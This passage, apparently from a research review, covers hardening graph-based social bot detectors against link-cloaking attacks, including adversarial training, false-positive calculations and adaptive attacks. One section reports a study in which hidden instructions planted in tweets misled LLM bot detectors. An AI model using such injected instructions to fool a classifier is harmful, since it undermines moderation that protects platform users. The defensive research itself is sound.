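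*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tries to find the added links themselves. It uses a link prediction model to remove the half of the links that look most suspicious, then trains a second model on small pieces of the remaining graph to learn which links normally form. Links that are unlikely under the second model get a high suspicion score. For nodes with more links, the score also includes the output of an outlier detector based on the mix of classes among their neighbours.

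Added links can make each other look normal. If a node has three neighbours in one class, a single new neighbour from another class stands out, but if three are added from that class, the link models may accept them all. The outlier detector is there to catch such nodes by the mixture of classes among their neighbours.

When the type of attack was unknown, EDoG's average AUC was 0.86 for a single added link and 0.76 for several links attached directly to the target. The second case is closer to BoCloak with a budget of three or five. The tests used two citation networks and a company's graph of transaction rules, and the attacks on individual nodes had at most 20 targets in each graph. A mixture of classes is suspicious in a citation network because papers mostly cite others in their field, but a mixture of humans and bots is normal for many accounts on a social network.

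Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about EDoG and used only the least suspicious quarter of links. For single-link attacks, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.0% on one citation network and from 24.6% to 14.6% on the transaction graph. Avoiding detection evidently made the attack less effective, but this attacker only filtered links by scores computed before the attack. One who searched for the combination of links that would best fool both the classifier and EDoG might do better.

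Different attacks also leave different traces. *DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) found that about four network attributes were generally enough to characterise an attack's preferences, and used such attributes to identify which of three attacks had altered a graph. A detector that has learned Nettack's traces may therefore miss BoCloak's. Copied profiles are another gap. *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proposes another detector of altered neighbourhoods but leaves changes to features for future work.

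### Posts and behaviour over months

Mukherjee and colleagues recommended using content and behaviour signals. A platform could apply this by checking whether an account's topics, writing style, active hours and conversations remain plausible over several months. Posting steadily used to require human labour or obvious repetition, but a language model can now write varied posts in a consistent voice at little cost. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan warn that generative AI can also produce realistic biographies and profile pictures.

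Recent evidence suggests that posts alone are a weak signal. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, a 2026 conference poster, Orenstein and Birman tested three small open language models as bot detectors on 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20. Each model received the account's tweets and metadata. One model was close to chance even before any tweets were changed. When a language model rewrote the bots' tweets to look more legitimate, accuracy fell by about 35% for Gemma and 10% for Llama. Hidden instructions in the tweets, meant to mislead the detector, reduced accuracy more, by up to 48%.

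The defence combines several models, some of which check for signs of manipulation before others classify the account. Under attack, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 86.2% and caught 85.5% of bots, but it also wrongly flagged 13% of humans. It is unclear how this compares with performance before the attack, because the poster gives an average accuracy of 90.0% for the two better models, while the error rates beside it imply 83.7% on a sample with equal numbers of bots and humans.

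These tests classified each account once, from its existing posts, so they don't show whether months of observation would help. The most durable evidence may come from the bot's purpose. A fake follower has to follow customers and a propaganda account has to spread its message, however human its other posts look. An operator can hide this work among ordinary activity, but then needs more bots for the same effect. Conversations are also hard to fake if the platform counts replies from established users, because the operator then needs real people to respond.

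### How many people a check would flag

Suppose that 1,000 disguised bots are hidden among TwiBot-22's 860,057 humans and that a check catches 90% of the bots. If the check wrongly flags 1% of humans, it flags 900 disguised bots and about 8,600 people, so only 9.5% of those flagged are disguised bots. In general, the share is

$$\frac{cD}{cD+fH}$$

where $D$ is the number of disguised bots, $c$ the share that the check catches, $H$ the number of humans and $f$ the false-positive rate. The table keeps the 1,000 bots and the 90% catch rate.

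| False-positive rate | Humans flagged | Disguised bots as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43,003 | 2% |
| 1% | 8,601 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 860 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 86 | 91% |

The calculation leaves out ordinary bots, which the check might also flag and which the platform would want to find. It also assumes how many disguised bots there are, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000, the share at a 1% false-positive rate would be 51%.

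The false-positive rates in the published tests are far too high for this use. Orenstein and Birman's defence has a rate of 13%. At that rate, the check would wrongly flag about 112,000 humans, and fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would be a disguised bot. At 15%, it would wrongly flag 129,000 humans.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate either. If the scores of real and fake accounts followed bell curves of equal width, SybilEdge's AUC of 0.91 would mean catching about a third of fake accounts while flagging 1% of real accounts. On Facebook, where about 5% of active accounts are fake, that would be useful because 64% of flagged accounts would be fake. In the TwiBot-22 example, with only 1,000 targets, under 4% of flagged accounts would be.

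Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms if the signals don't wrongly flag the same people. Suppose that two checks each catch 90% of disguised bots and wrongly flag 1% of humans, and that the platform acts only when both flag an account. If their errors are independent, the combined check catches 810 bots and flags 86 humans, so 90% of the flagged accounts are disguised bots. But a newcomer can have few links, a fast-changing neighbourhood and hardly any follow-backs, all for innocent reasons. If a fifth of the humans flagged by one check are also flagged by the other, the number of humans flagged by both rises to 1,720 and the share of bots falls to 32%.

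Repeated checks can increase the number of humans falsely flagged. If a monthly check had a 1% false-positive rate and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag 11% of humans, or about 98,000 people, at least once in a year. If it flagged the same people every time, the total would stay at 8,600, but they would face suspicion every month.

### Banning, review and verification

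With these error rates, a platform shouldn't ban accounts automatically. At 9.5%, about nine bans in ten would fall on real people, not counting bans on ordinary bots. Extending bans to connected accounts would make this worse, because most of the accounts banned first would be real people with real friends. It would also let bot operators harm others by having bots follow them, which requires no permission. A platform should be especially reluctant to punish an account for followers it didn't choose.

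Human review reduces the harm but takes a lot of time. At ten minutes an account, reviewing the 9,500 flagged accounts would take almost 1,600 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters for each disguised bot on the list. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they identified 80% of the disguised bots and mistook 5% of the humans for bots, the platform would ban 720 bots and 430 people.

Reviewers need evidence they can examine, which a score alone doesn't provide. SybilEdge has an advantage because it can show which people rejected an account and how those people usually respond to fakes and real users. Reviewers also need evidence the detector hasn't already used, such as registration records or the dates of links, because otherwise they may repeat its mistakes.

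Breuer and colleagues found many real people among SybilEdge's false positives who were sending large numbers of unwanted friend requests. A temporary limit on new requests would suit both these people and bots, so the platform wouldn't have to tell them apart. It would also slow an operator who was still building a disguise.

When most flagged accounts are human, a platform could also ask them for a phone number or another proof that is easy to provide for one account but hard to provide for thousands. If 10% of the 8,600 people didn't complete the check, 860 would lose access, so the request should come with a way to appeal. Identity documents are stronger evidence, but requiring them puts people who need anonymity at risk. Operators can also buy phone numbers or pay people to verify accounts, so a platform that adds every verified account to its human reference profile would include some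 of the best-disguised accounts.

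## Adversarial training restricted to feasible changes

Adversarial training changes the GNN itself, whereas a cloak detector works alongside it. The defender takes known bots, alters their links until the current detector classifies them as human, and then trains the detector to classify the altered accounts as bots. Mukherjee and colleagues give no procedure for doing this with only feasible changes. The most complete procedure comes from research on citation networks and needs several adjustments to suit a follow graph.

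### Training on the worst feasible loss

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the graph as it is. The loss grows as the detector gives less probability to the right label. With cross-entropy, a common choice, it is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the detector gives a bot a 90% chance of being a bot, that account adds 0.11 to the loss. If the most damaging feasible change would cut the figure to 20%, the account adds 1.61 in adversarial training, because the objective counts each bot at its worst:

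$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_{i\in\text{bots}}\ \max_{\Delta E\in\mathcal{F}_i(B)}\ell\big(f_\theta(G\oplus\Delta E)_i,\text{bot}\big)\;+\sum_{i\in\text{humans}}\ell\big(f_\theta(G)_i,\text{human}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $G\oplus\Delta E$ for the graph after the link changes $\Delta E$. The set $\mathcal{F}_i(B)$ contains the feasible changes around account $i$ within the edge budget $B$. The operator chooses changes from this set to maximise the loss, while the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise the overall objective. The term for human accounts has no maximum because people don't try to look like bots.

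In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) place a single maximum outside the sum, so one altered graph must maximise the total loss over all nodes. This takes less computation because the model processes only one graph per update. But links added for one bot can also affect other bots within two hops, which doesn't happen if each bot has its own altered copy of the graph.

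Keeping the true label after changing a node's links is easier to justify for bots than for academic papers, because a bot remains a bot whichever accounts it follows. Replacing most of a paper's citations may make it unclear which field the paper belongs to, and Gosch and colleagues point to evidence that changing more links than a node originally had usually alters its meaning.

Even with correct labels, adversarial training can help only if disguised bots still differ from people in some way the detector can measure. Suppose the altered bots have the same profiles and neighbourhoods as a group of real people, with six people for every bot. The detector minimises its loss by giving each account a one-in-seven chance of being a bot, so it still classifies all of them as human.

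### The training loop

Nobody can solve the objective exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between attacking the detector and updating it:

1. Train briefly on the unaltered graph.
2. Choose a batch of known bots.
3. Search for the feasible changes that most increase the current detector's loss on those bots.
4. Discard any changes that break the rules, or replace them with the nearest ones that don't.
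5. Update the weights using the altered bots, still labelled "bot", together with unaltered bots and humans.
6. Return to step 2, because the updated detector will have different weak points.

Accurate labels matter even more when choosing bots for adversarial training than they do in ordinary training. If a person's account is mislabelled as a bot, the search gives it an even more human neighbourhood, and the update then teaches the detector that such neighbourhoods belong to bots. A defender should therefore harden the detector on accounts whose labels people have checked, even if this leaves far fewer accounts to train on.

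The batch should also include newly created bots, because training only on edited accounts would leave out the easier attack. When Mukherjee and colleagues added new bots to Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22 instead of editing old ones, BoCloak's success rate was in the high 90s with one to three links.

Gosch and colleagues stop using the unaltered graph after a warm-up of ten epochs, or passes over the training data. A bot detector needs to keep using it, because most of the accounts it sees won't be disguised. A defender can set the balance with a mixing weight $\lambda$:

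$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

If $\lambda$ equals the share of bots that use cloaks, the training loss approximates the loss the platform would face in practice. The platform can only estimate that share, which would probably rise if cloaks worked well, so it makes sense to set $\lambda$ somewhat higher than the current estimate.

The defender also has to decide when to stop training. Gosch and colleagues attack a separate validation set after every update and stop when the loss on that set hasn't improved for 200 epochs. Each attack takes 20 steps, so every update to the weights requires about 40 attack steps, half for training and half for validation. These steps are the main reason adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training.

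### Keeping the search within the rules

Gosch and colleagues represent the attacker's changes as a matrix $P$, with a 1 for every link to add or remove. A bot detector also needs a mask $M$, which has a 1 for each change an operator can make and a 0 for every other change:

$$\tilde{A}=A+(\mathbf{1}-2A)\odot P\odot M$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry of $\mathbf{1}-2A$ is 1 where there is no link, so the change adds a link, and −1 where there is already a link, so the change removes it.

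For an operator's account $t$, the entries $M_{tv}$ are 1. The entry $M_{vt}$ is 1 if $v$ is a helper bot or already follows $t$, and 0 if $v$ is a human who doesn't follow $t$. Gosch and colleagues need only half of the matrix because their graphs are undirected, but on a follow graph the two halves have different rules.

BotRGCN stores each follow twice, as "following" for one account and "follower" for the other, so the search has to change both entries together. Otherwise the detector will train on graphs in which Alice follows Bob but Bob doesn't have Alice as a follower.

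The mask should apply during the search, not only afterwards. Otherwise the rules could block most of the changes the search selects, as they probably did with Nettack, and the training examples would be mostly harmless. The defender would see a low loss on the "attacked" graph and could wrongly conclude that the detector was robust.

The search also can't adjust a link gradually, because a link is either present or absent. Gosch and colleagues get around this by letting each entry of $P$ take any value from 0 to 1. They repeatedly shift these values in the direction that increases the loss, then turn the fractions back into whole links.

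This conversion matters more when the budget is small. If the search divides a budget of one equally among five links, the link it finally selects may do less damage than the five fractions did together. For a budget this small, a defender could use the fractional search to find a few dozen promising links and then test each as a whole link.

### A budget for each account

When the search attacks many accounts at once, it needs a limit on changes per account as well as a limit on the total. Suppose that bot A has three possible links with damage scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and bot B has one with a score of 0.4. With only a total limit of three changes, the search adds all three links to A. If each bot can have only one change, the search adds A's most damaging link and B's only link, so the detector trains on two altered bots instead of one.

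Gosch and colleagues developed an attack, LR-BCD, that enforces limits of this kind. It sorts the candidate changes by size and accepts each one that fits within both the total budget and the budgets of the two nodes involved. It extends PR-BCD, which has only a total budget and is one of the older attacks in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests.

The total number of changes is a poor limit on its own. In Cora-ML, a citation network, 5% of the links amounts to 798 changes, but the average node has fewer than six links, so an attacker could replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes and leave the rest alone.

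Their usual budget for a node is half its number of links, rounded down, which would work badly for bots. Most bots in Cresci-2015 have no recorded links, so their budget would be zero. A typical TwiBot-22 bot with three links could change only one. An account with few links can follow somebody as easily as an account with many, so a fixed budget, like those in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, is more realistic.

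The budget should also apply only to accounts that the operator controls. LR-BCD counts each change against the nodes at both ends, which would limit how many bots could follow the same little-known person, even though that person usually cannot control who follows them.

### Searching a graph of a million accounts

Storing one four-byte number for each of the roughly one trillion possible follows in TwiBot-22 would take 4 terabytes. The feasibility rules leave about 1.14 million possible new links for a single bot, which need less than 5 megabytes. A batch of 1,000 bots needs about 4.6 gigabytes.

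PR-BCD and LR-BCD search one random block of possible link changes at a time, keep the most useful ones and replace the others with new candidates. Gosch and colleagues used blocks of three million on arXiv, the largest graph they tested. At that size, a 20-step search could examine at most 60 million links, about 5% of the options for 1,000 bots.

A partial search may be good enough for training because many links have nearly the same effect. If the defender tests 1,000 random links for one bot, it is almost certain to find at least one of the most damaging 1% and has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the most damaging 0.1%. Searching combinations is harder because a bot with a budget of five links has more than $10^{28}$ possible sets. The defender therefore has to build a set gradually and may miss links that are harmful only in combination.

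Gosch and colleagues report that adversarial training on arXiv needed less than 20 gigabytes of memory and about 10 seconds per epoch, so their maximum of 3,000 epochs would take just over eight hours. They estimate that the earlier approach, which considers every possible link at once, would have needed several terabytes of memory.

The choice of attack also affects how long training takes. On BotSim-24, Mukherjee and colleagues measured running times of 0.1 seconds for BoCloak, 2.1 for PR-BCD and 19.7 for Nettack. If these times are for one target, altering 1,000 bots in each of 100 epochs would take about three hours with BoCloak and 23 days with Nettack. Larger networks may take longer, since BotSim-24 has fewer than 3,000 accounts, and the BoCloak estimate leaves out the time it needs to learn its distance measure beforehand. BoCloak imitates disguises that already work instead of looking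 for the most damaging links, so training on it alone would underestimate the worst case.

### Where the weakness goes

Even a perfect search protects the detector only against the changes that the search covers. For example, suppose a toy detector takes a weighted average of three values: the account's own, the mean of the accounts it follows and the mean of its followers. It labels the account a bot if the average is above 0.5. A bot's own value is 0.6, and its other two values are 0.9. Following humans lowers the second value to 0.1, and gaining human followers lowers the third by the same amount.

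| Weights (own, followed, followers) | No attack | Follows humans | Gains human followers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.84 | **0.36** | 0.68 | **0.20** |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | **0.36** | **0.20** |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.20** |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Bold scores are successful evasions. The detector in the first row relies mostly on the accounts that a bot follows, so a bot can escape by following humans. If the defender trains against that attack alone, the detector might learn the weights in the second row. It then catches the bot that follows humans, with a score of 0.68, but misses the bot if it gains human followers, which lowers the score to 0.36. The original detector would have caught this second attack, so the training has moved the weakness from the accounts a bot follows to the accounts that follow it.

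This is a serious risk for any training that treats human follow-backs as impossible. Some people follow bots, and an operator can get a similar effect by using helper bots that pass as human. Training against each attack separately might lead to the result in the third row, where the detector withstands either attack alone but not both together.

To resist both at once, the detector must put a weight of more than 0.8 on the account's own value, as in the last row. That detector hardly uses the graph, so it misses some bots even when nobody attacks. For example, a bot with an own value of 0.4 and bot-like neighbours scores 0.80 with the first set of weights but only 0.45 with the last. The set of feasible changes therefore needs to match what an operator can realistically do. An operator can exploit any feasible change the set leaves out, while including unrealistic changes teaches the detector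 to ignore useful evidence.

The second row also puts real people at risk. A person with an own value of 0.2 might follow ordinary people (mean 0.1) but have mostly bots as followers (mean 0.9). The original detector scores this person 0.28, but the hardened one scores them 0.60 and flags the account. An operator could cause this deliberately by having bots follow someone. The defender can guard against it by adding a maximum to the human term of the objective, so training also covers humans with unwanted bot followers.

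### What earlier tests got wrong

Several research groups tried adversarial training on GNNs before 2023, and some reported that it made the models more robust. Gosch and colleagues found that these groups' test setup exaggerated the benefit. The tests were *transductive*, meaning the training graph already included the test nodes, without their labels. A model could therefore achieve perfect robustness by storing the original graph and using it in place of any altered one.

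They showed that something similar can happen in practice. After adversarial training on the citation network Cora, one model was 82.0% accurate without an attack and still 81.7% accurate when the attacker could change as many links as the graph contained. The model had learned to match each node's features to a label and largely ignore the links.

It could do this because of *self-training*, in which an ordinary model first guesses the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a new model then trains on those guesses. In a transductive test, the guesses include the test nodes and come from the unaltered graph, so the new model has already trained on a guessed label for each test node. Gosch and colleagues re-examined a method from 2019 and found that most of its benefit came from self-training. Adversarial training without self-training sometimes made the model less robust.

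Mukherjee and colleagues' editing tests would have the same problem if a defender used them to evaluate adversarial training. Those tests change the links of bots in the graph the detector trained on, so a hardened detector could do well by memorizing the accounts. The tests that add new bots are better for this evaluation because the detector can't have memorized accounts that didn't exist during training.

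### How much adversarial training added

Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. They also used a more flexible model, GPRGNN:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{L}^k H\Big)$$

$H$ holds the nodes' features after a small neural network has processed them, and $\hat{L}^k$ spreads those features across $k$ links. GPRGNN learns the weights $\gamma_k$, which are fixed in a standard graph convolutional network (GCN), so adversarial training can reduce its reliance on whichever distances an attacker exploits.

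The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, another citation network, when LR-BCD can change up to 25% of the links. The figures combine the baseline and the differences that Gosch and colleagues report.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training only | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| GAT | 29.4% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
| GPRGNN | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |

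The hardened GPRGNN beats the ordinary GCN by almost 25 points under attack, and its accuracy without an attack is 73.7%, slightly above the GCN's 72.0%. But adversarial training accounts for only about six of the 25 points. Self-training adds 13, and the change of model adds the rest.

Adversarial training adds less than two points for the GCN, which is within the margin of error, but 15 points for GAT. A detector that can learn how much weight to give each neighbour may therefore benefit more. BotRGCN averages neighbours in a fixed way, as the GCN does, so it may also gain little.

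Self-training is also riskier on a social network than on a citation network, because the second model would learn from bots that the first had labelled "human".

The limits on each node affected what the models learned. Without them, GPRGNN gave most of its weight to even distances, especially zero and two. A node's own features can reach a neighbour and return in two steps, so the model was mainly using information about the node itself. With the limits, it kept using information from neighbours. A bot detector that stopped doing so could perform much worse, since on TwiBot-22 BotRGCN depends heavily on the graph.

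Two other results suggest caution in applying this to bot detection. In the Squirrel network, links often join nodes of different classes, as they do around bots with many human neighbours. With 25% of its links open to attack, hardening raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 28.4% to 33.8%, but the standard errors of these figures are about four and five points. Accuracy without an attack fell from 40.0% to 37.8%.

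The other result comes from arXiv, where self-training isn't possible because every training node has a label. Training against an attack that changes 5% of links improved GPRGNN's accuracy against LR-BCD by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on how many links LR-BCD could change, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by one point. It also made the model slightly worse against PR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues report that after training against a stronger attack, which changed 10% of links, an attacker needed twice as many changes to make the model perform worse than one that ignores the graph. Even so, the arXiv results support adversarial training much less strongly than the Citeseer results do.

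They also calculated robustness certificates, which prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a prediction. On Citeseer, three added links provably could not change a correct prediction for 1.7% of nodes with the GCN, 44.1% with an ordinary GPRGNN and 69.1% with the hardened version. The certification method averages predictions over many random versions of the graph, in which each missing link has a 1% chance of appearing. On a million-account network, this would give each account about 10,000 random links, so TwiBot-22 would need very different settings.

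Gosch and colleagues showed that adversarial training can work on graphs, but they used mostly citation networks, and their attacks could add or remove any link within the budgets. They did not test training restricted to changes a bot operator can make.

### Adversarial training for bot detectors

Researchers were using adversarial examples to improve bot detectors before most detectors used GNNs. In *Better safe than sorry* (2019), Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues trained with altered bots but had no rules about links. Mukherjee and colleagues classify the work as an attack on account features that ignores network structure.

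Some recent detectors use similar techniques for a different purpose. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *GAA-BD*, combine synthetic accounts with adversarial training. Their stated aim is to correct for the data containing far fewer bots than humans. They report that their detector outperforms existing ones and is more robust, but their abstract mentions no limit on what an operator can change. More varied bots in the training data could make a detector more accurate without preparing it for an operator who chooses links to deceive it.

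Other researchers try to clean the graph instead. *RABot* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that learns which links to ignore, and also addresses class imbalance. It consistently beat the alternatives in tests on three datasets with four types of GNN. *TRUST* (Xu, Hu and colleagues) focuses on bots that deliberately interact with real users. It combines a cleaner graph with account labels that the model predicts with high confidence. This resembles self-training, so a test of its robustness should keep the test accounts out of the training graph.

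The closest work to feasible adversarial training comes from research on helper bots. The one-helper attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 succeeded more than 73% of the time on Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22. The detectors caught fewer than 13% of the helpers, and as few as 0.06% on Cresci-2015. A 2025 follow-up, *Node injection-based adversarial attack and defense on social bot detection*, also covers defence. *Social bot detection on Twitter*, published by Liu, Xie and colleagues in 2024, covers evaluating and improving robustness.

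Of this work, the 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues has the clearest feasibility limits, which are based on the attributes of real users. Mukherjee and colleagues say that all three helper-bot papers leave open which neighbourhoods are vulnerable and how an operator could build them under limits on timing and behaviour, so by their account none of the three covers the full set of feasible changes.

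A defender could still use the 2023 attack in a training loop. Each attack would produce two examples, the target and its helper, both labelled "bot". Attacks on GNNs often produce a helper as an abstract vector, but Wang and colleagues added a step that converts the vector back into a profile, so the defender can check whether an operator could create the account.

The defender would have to correct the odd combinations that these limits allow, such as a helper with thousands of posts but no text. Otherwise the detector could learn to recognise helpers by their missing text. It would then do well on the altered accounts used in training, but a real operator could avoid detection by adding text to the helper's posts.

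## Whether hardening holds against attacks it was not trained on

A detector trained on any simulated attack can learn quirks of the simulation, such as a helper account's missing text, and bot operators don't have to use the attacks that a defender trains on. Most of the evidence on how well hardening carries over to other attacks comes from malware detectors, text classifiers and citation networks rather than bot detectors.

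### Does training need realistic attacks?

Defenders may choose to train on unrealistic attacks because they are usually faster to run. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects a model against realistic attacks. For each of three tasks, they ran a realistic attack on three models: one without hardening, one hardened with an unrealistic attack and one hardened with a realistic attack.

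In the text task, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one swaps characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The second task, botnet detection, concerns the network traffic of infected computers, not social media accounts. Its realistic attack keeps traffic statistics consistent, so that more packets always mean more bytes, while its unrealistic attack, PGD, changes the numbers freely. In the malware task, the realistic attack alters a Windows program and runs it to check that it still works, while the unrealistic attack, again PGD, changes only the numbers that describe the program.

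The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task and dataset | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, Tweet Offensive | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Network traffic, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Network traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Network traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
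| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for network traffic, helped a little with text, and made no measurable difference to malware detection. Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic examples in the text and malware tasks, but accuracy still never reached the level achieved with realistic examples.

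The perfect scores for network traffic are limited evidence, because the attack test used only botnet traffic and a model that labelled all traffic "botnet" would also score 100%. The paper also reports these results inconsistently, since its text gives a gain of about 96 points and an accuracy of 99.7%. But the two kinds of training perform about equally well in every version of the results.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how realistic and unrealistic attacks change an example. For network traffic, both attacks moved examples in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved examples roughly 2,000 times as far. For text, the two attacks closely matched in direction and distance,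 but the realistic one produced more varied examples, which may be why training on the unrealistic one gave only partial protection.

This explanation is plausible but rests on three tasks that also differed in other ways. For example, the malware detector was a random forest, which PGD can't attack directly, so Dyrmishi and colleagues created the PGD examples using a separate neural network. Those examples might have helped more if PGD could have attacked the detector itself.

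The malware task also included a third attack, MoEvA2, whose examples satisfied every rule the researchers wrote. Training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, no better than without hardening. Rules can therefore exclude impossible examples, but the examples that remain can still differ from those attackers would create. A feasible set for bots has the same limitation, because a search can follow the rules and still find different links from those an operator would choose.

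A defender can check whether training on one attack is likely to protect against another by comparing the changes the two attacks make. Because BotRGCN keeps the two link directions separate, an attack that adds human followers changes different inputs from one that follows humans, and the cosine similarity between the two sets of link changes is zero. Training on one may therefore do little against the other, as the example of the shifting weights showed. A follow from a helper bot that passes as human more closely resembles a follow from a human, so training on impossible follows from humans might still protect against such bots.

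### Broad rules or narrow ones

Broad rules allow more changes in training than operators can probably make, which is safer if the defender's assumptions are wrong. Narrow rules should lead to fewer errors on ordinary accounts, because the detector can keep relying on evidence that operators can't fake.

The network traffic results don't support this second argument. On the Virut dataset, the AUC on unaltered traffic fell from 0.80 to 0.79 after unrealistic training and to 0.72 after realistic training, so training on the narrower attack lowered it more. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the model, which is meant to protect ordinary accuracy. The difference may come from that choice rather than from the rules.

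Detectors are usually trained on unrealistic examples because these are faster to generate, but speed matters much less as a reason for bot detectors. A realistic malware example took about 45 seconds to generate because the researchers had to run each altered program. For bots, a defender can use a table to check whether an operator could add a link, and the feasibility rules leave fewer links to search.

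It therefore makes sense to train mainly on feasible changes and add human follow-backs in proportion to how often they happen. If one person in fifty follows back and each bot follows four people, about 8% of the altered bots in each training batch could have a human follower. A platform can estimate the follow-back rate from bots it has already caught, though those bots may have been less convincing than the ones it missed.

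### When the attacker knows the defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences for GNNs and found that researchers had tested almost none of them this way. Researchers usually designed an attack against an ordinary GNN and then ran the defended one on the altered graph. That shows whether the defence blocks one set of changes, but not whether an attacker could find others that get past it.

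Before running any experiments, they chose seven popular defences, including GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN, the three that Mukherjee and colleagues later added to bot detectors. They tuned the defences to withstand adaptive attacks, because many did poorly with the settings their inventors recommended. They then attacked each one with full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data.

Robustness fell by 40% on average compared with the usual tests. It was measured as the area under a curve of accuracy against the number of changed links, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one number of changes. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GNN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND kept some of its advantage in some settings. SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before classifying it, did worst. Its accuracy on the citation network Cora ML fell below 24%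 when the attacker changed only 2% of the links.

An initial version of the attack took about half an hour to develop for one defence and three days for SVD-GCN, so it is reasonable to expect researchers who propose a cloak detector to try such an attack themselves.

The 40% figure won't transfer to bot detection. Both main datasets are citation networks with fewer than 2,500 nodes, where most links join papers in the same field, and the attacker could change any link within the budget. An adaptive attacker limited to feasible changes would do less damage. But two of the more detailed findings are relevant to bot detection. The number of changes needed to flip a node's classification was usually proportional to its number of links, which fits the dilution argument. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard and GRAND. Since bot operators can unfollow accounts freely, a test should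 include deletions as well as additions.

The results for BoCloak don't fill this gap. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the defences they tested as "non-adaptive", meaning that they were designed without knowledge of the attack. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because they considered it an unsolved problem that needed its own paper. Gosch and colleagues studied it in 2023, and their mixed results on arXiv show that a detector can improve against one attack without becoming more robust in general.

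### What a test of a cloak detector must assume

Adversarial training has no separate part for an attacker to get around, so an adaptive test can search for the most damaging changes to the finished detector. A cloak detector adds a second check, and the attack has to get past both. The test should assume that the attacker knows:

- which features describe each neighbour and how the detector weights them
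- the reference profiles, the distance measure and the value of $\varepsilon$
- the threshold for an account with a given number of links
- the GNN's weights and the rule that combines its verdict with the cloak detector's
- when the platform checks accounts and how much of their history it keeps.

The attacker should still be limited to feasible changes, because knowing the threshold doesn't let them backdate an account or make a particular person follow it.

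Few operators would know all of this, so a second test could assume that the attacker knows the general design but not the profiles or thresholds, and learns by seeing which of its accounts the platform removes. Mukherjee and colleagues assume something similar. If a defence passes only this second test, its protection depends on secrecy. That protection may not last, because an operator with 1,000 bots gets up to 1,000 clues from every round of bans by seeing which accounts are removed and which survive.

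An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that hard cut-offs, such as a rule that drops every link below a similarity threshold, can keep a search from finding links that would help an attacker without making those links harmless. The cloak detector's threshold could have the same effect. Testers should therefore try several kinds of search and report the most successful one for each bot.

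They could also start with altered graphs that have already fooled other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues released a collection of these as a minimum test, but warned that passing it proves little, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed before an attack was designed specifically for that defence. A similar collection for bots would save researchers work, but releasing it publicly would give operators examples to copy.

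### Proofs based on random copies of the graph

Even the best attack gives only an upper bound on a detector's robustness. A robustness certificate guarantees a minimum level of robustness against all changes within a set limit, including those nobody has thought of.

Researchers often obtain certificates through *randomised smoothing*. A platform would make thousands of randomly altered copies of the graph, run the detector on each and take a majority vote. If an attacker can influence only a small share of the copies and the vote isn't close, they can't change the result. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works on any classifier without modification. A platform could therefore treat the GNN and the cloak detector as a single classifier and certify their combined verdict.

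Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, developed certificates for attackers who control whole nodes and can rewrite all their features. In each copy of the graph, the method deletes every link with probability $p_d$ and hides every node's features with probability $p_a$. A controlled neighbour can influence a copy only if its link survives and its features remain visible. Suppose $\rho$ controlled neighbours each have one link to the account and no other route to it. The share of copies that they can influence is

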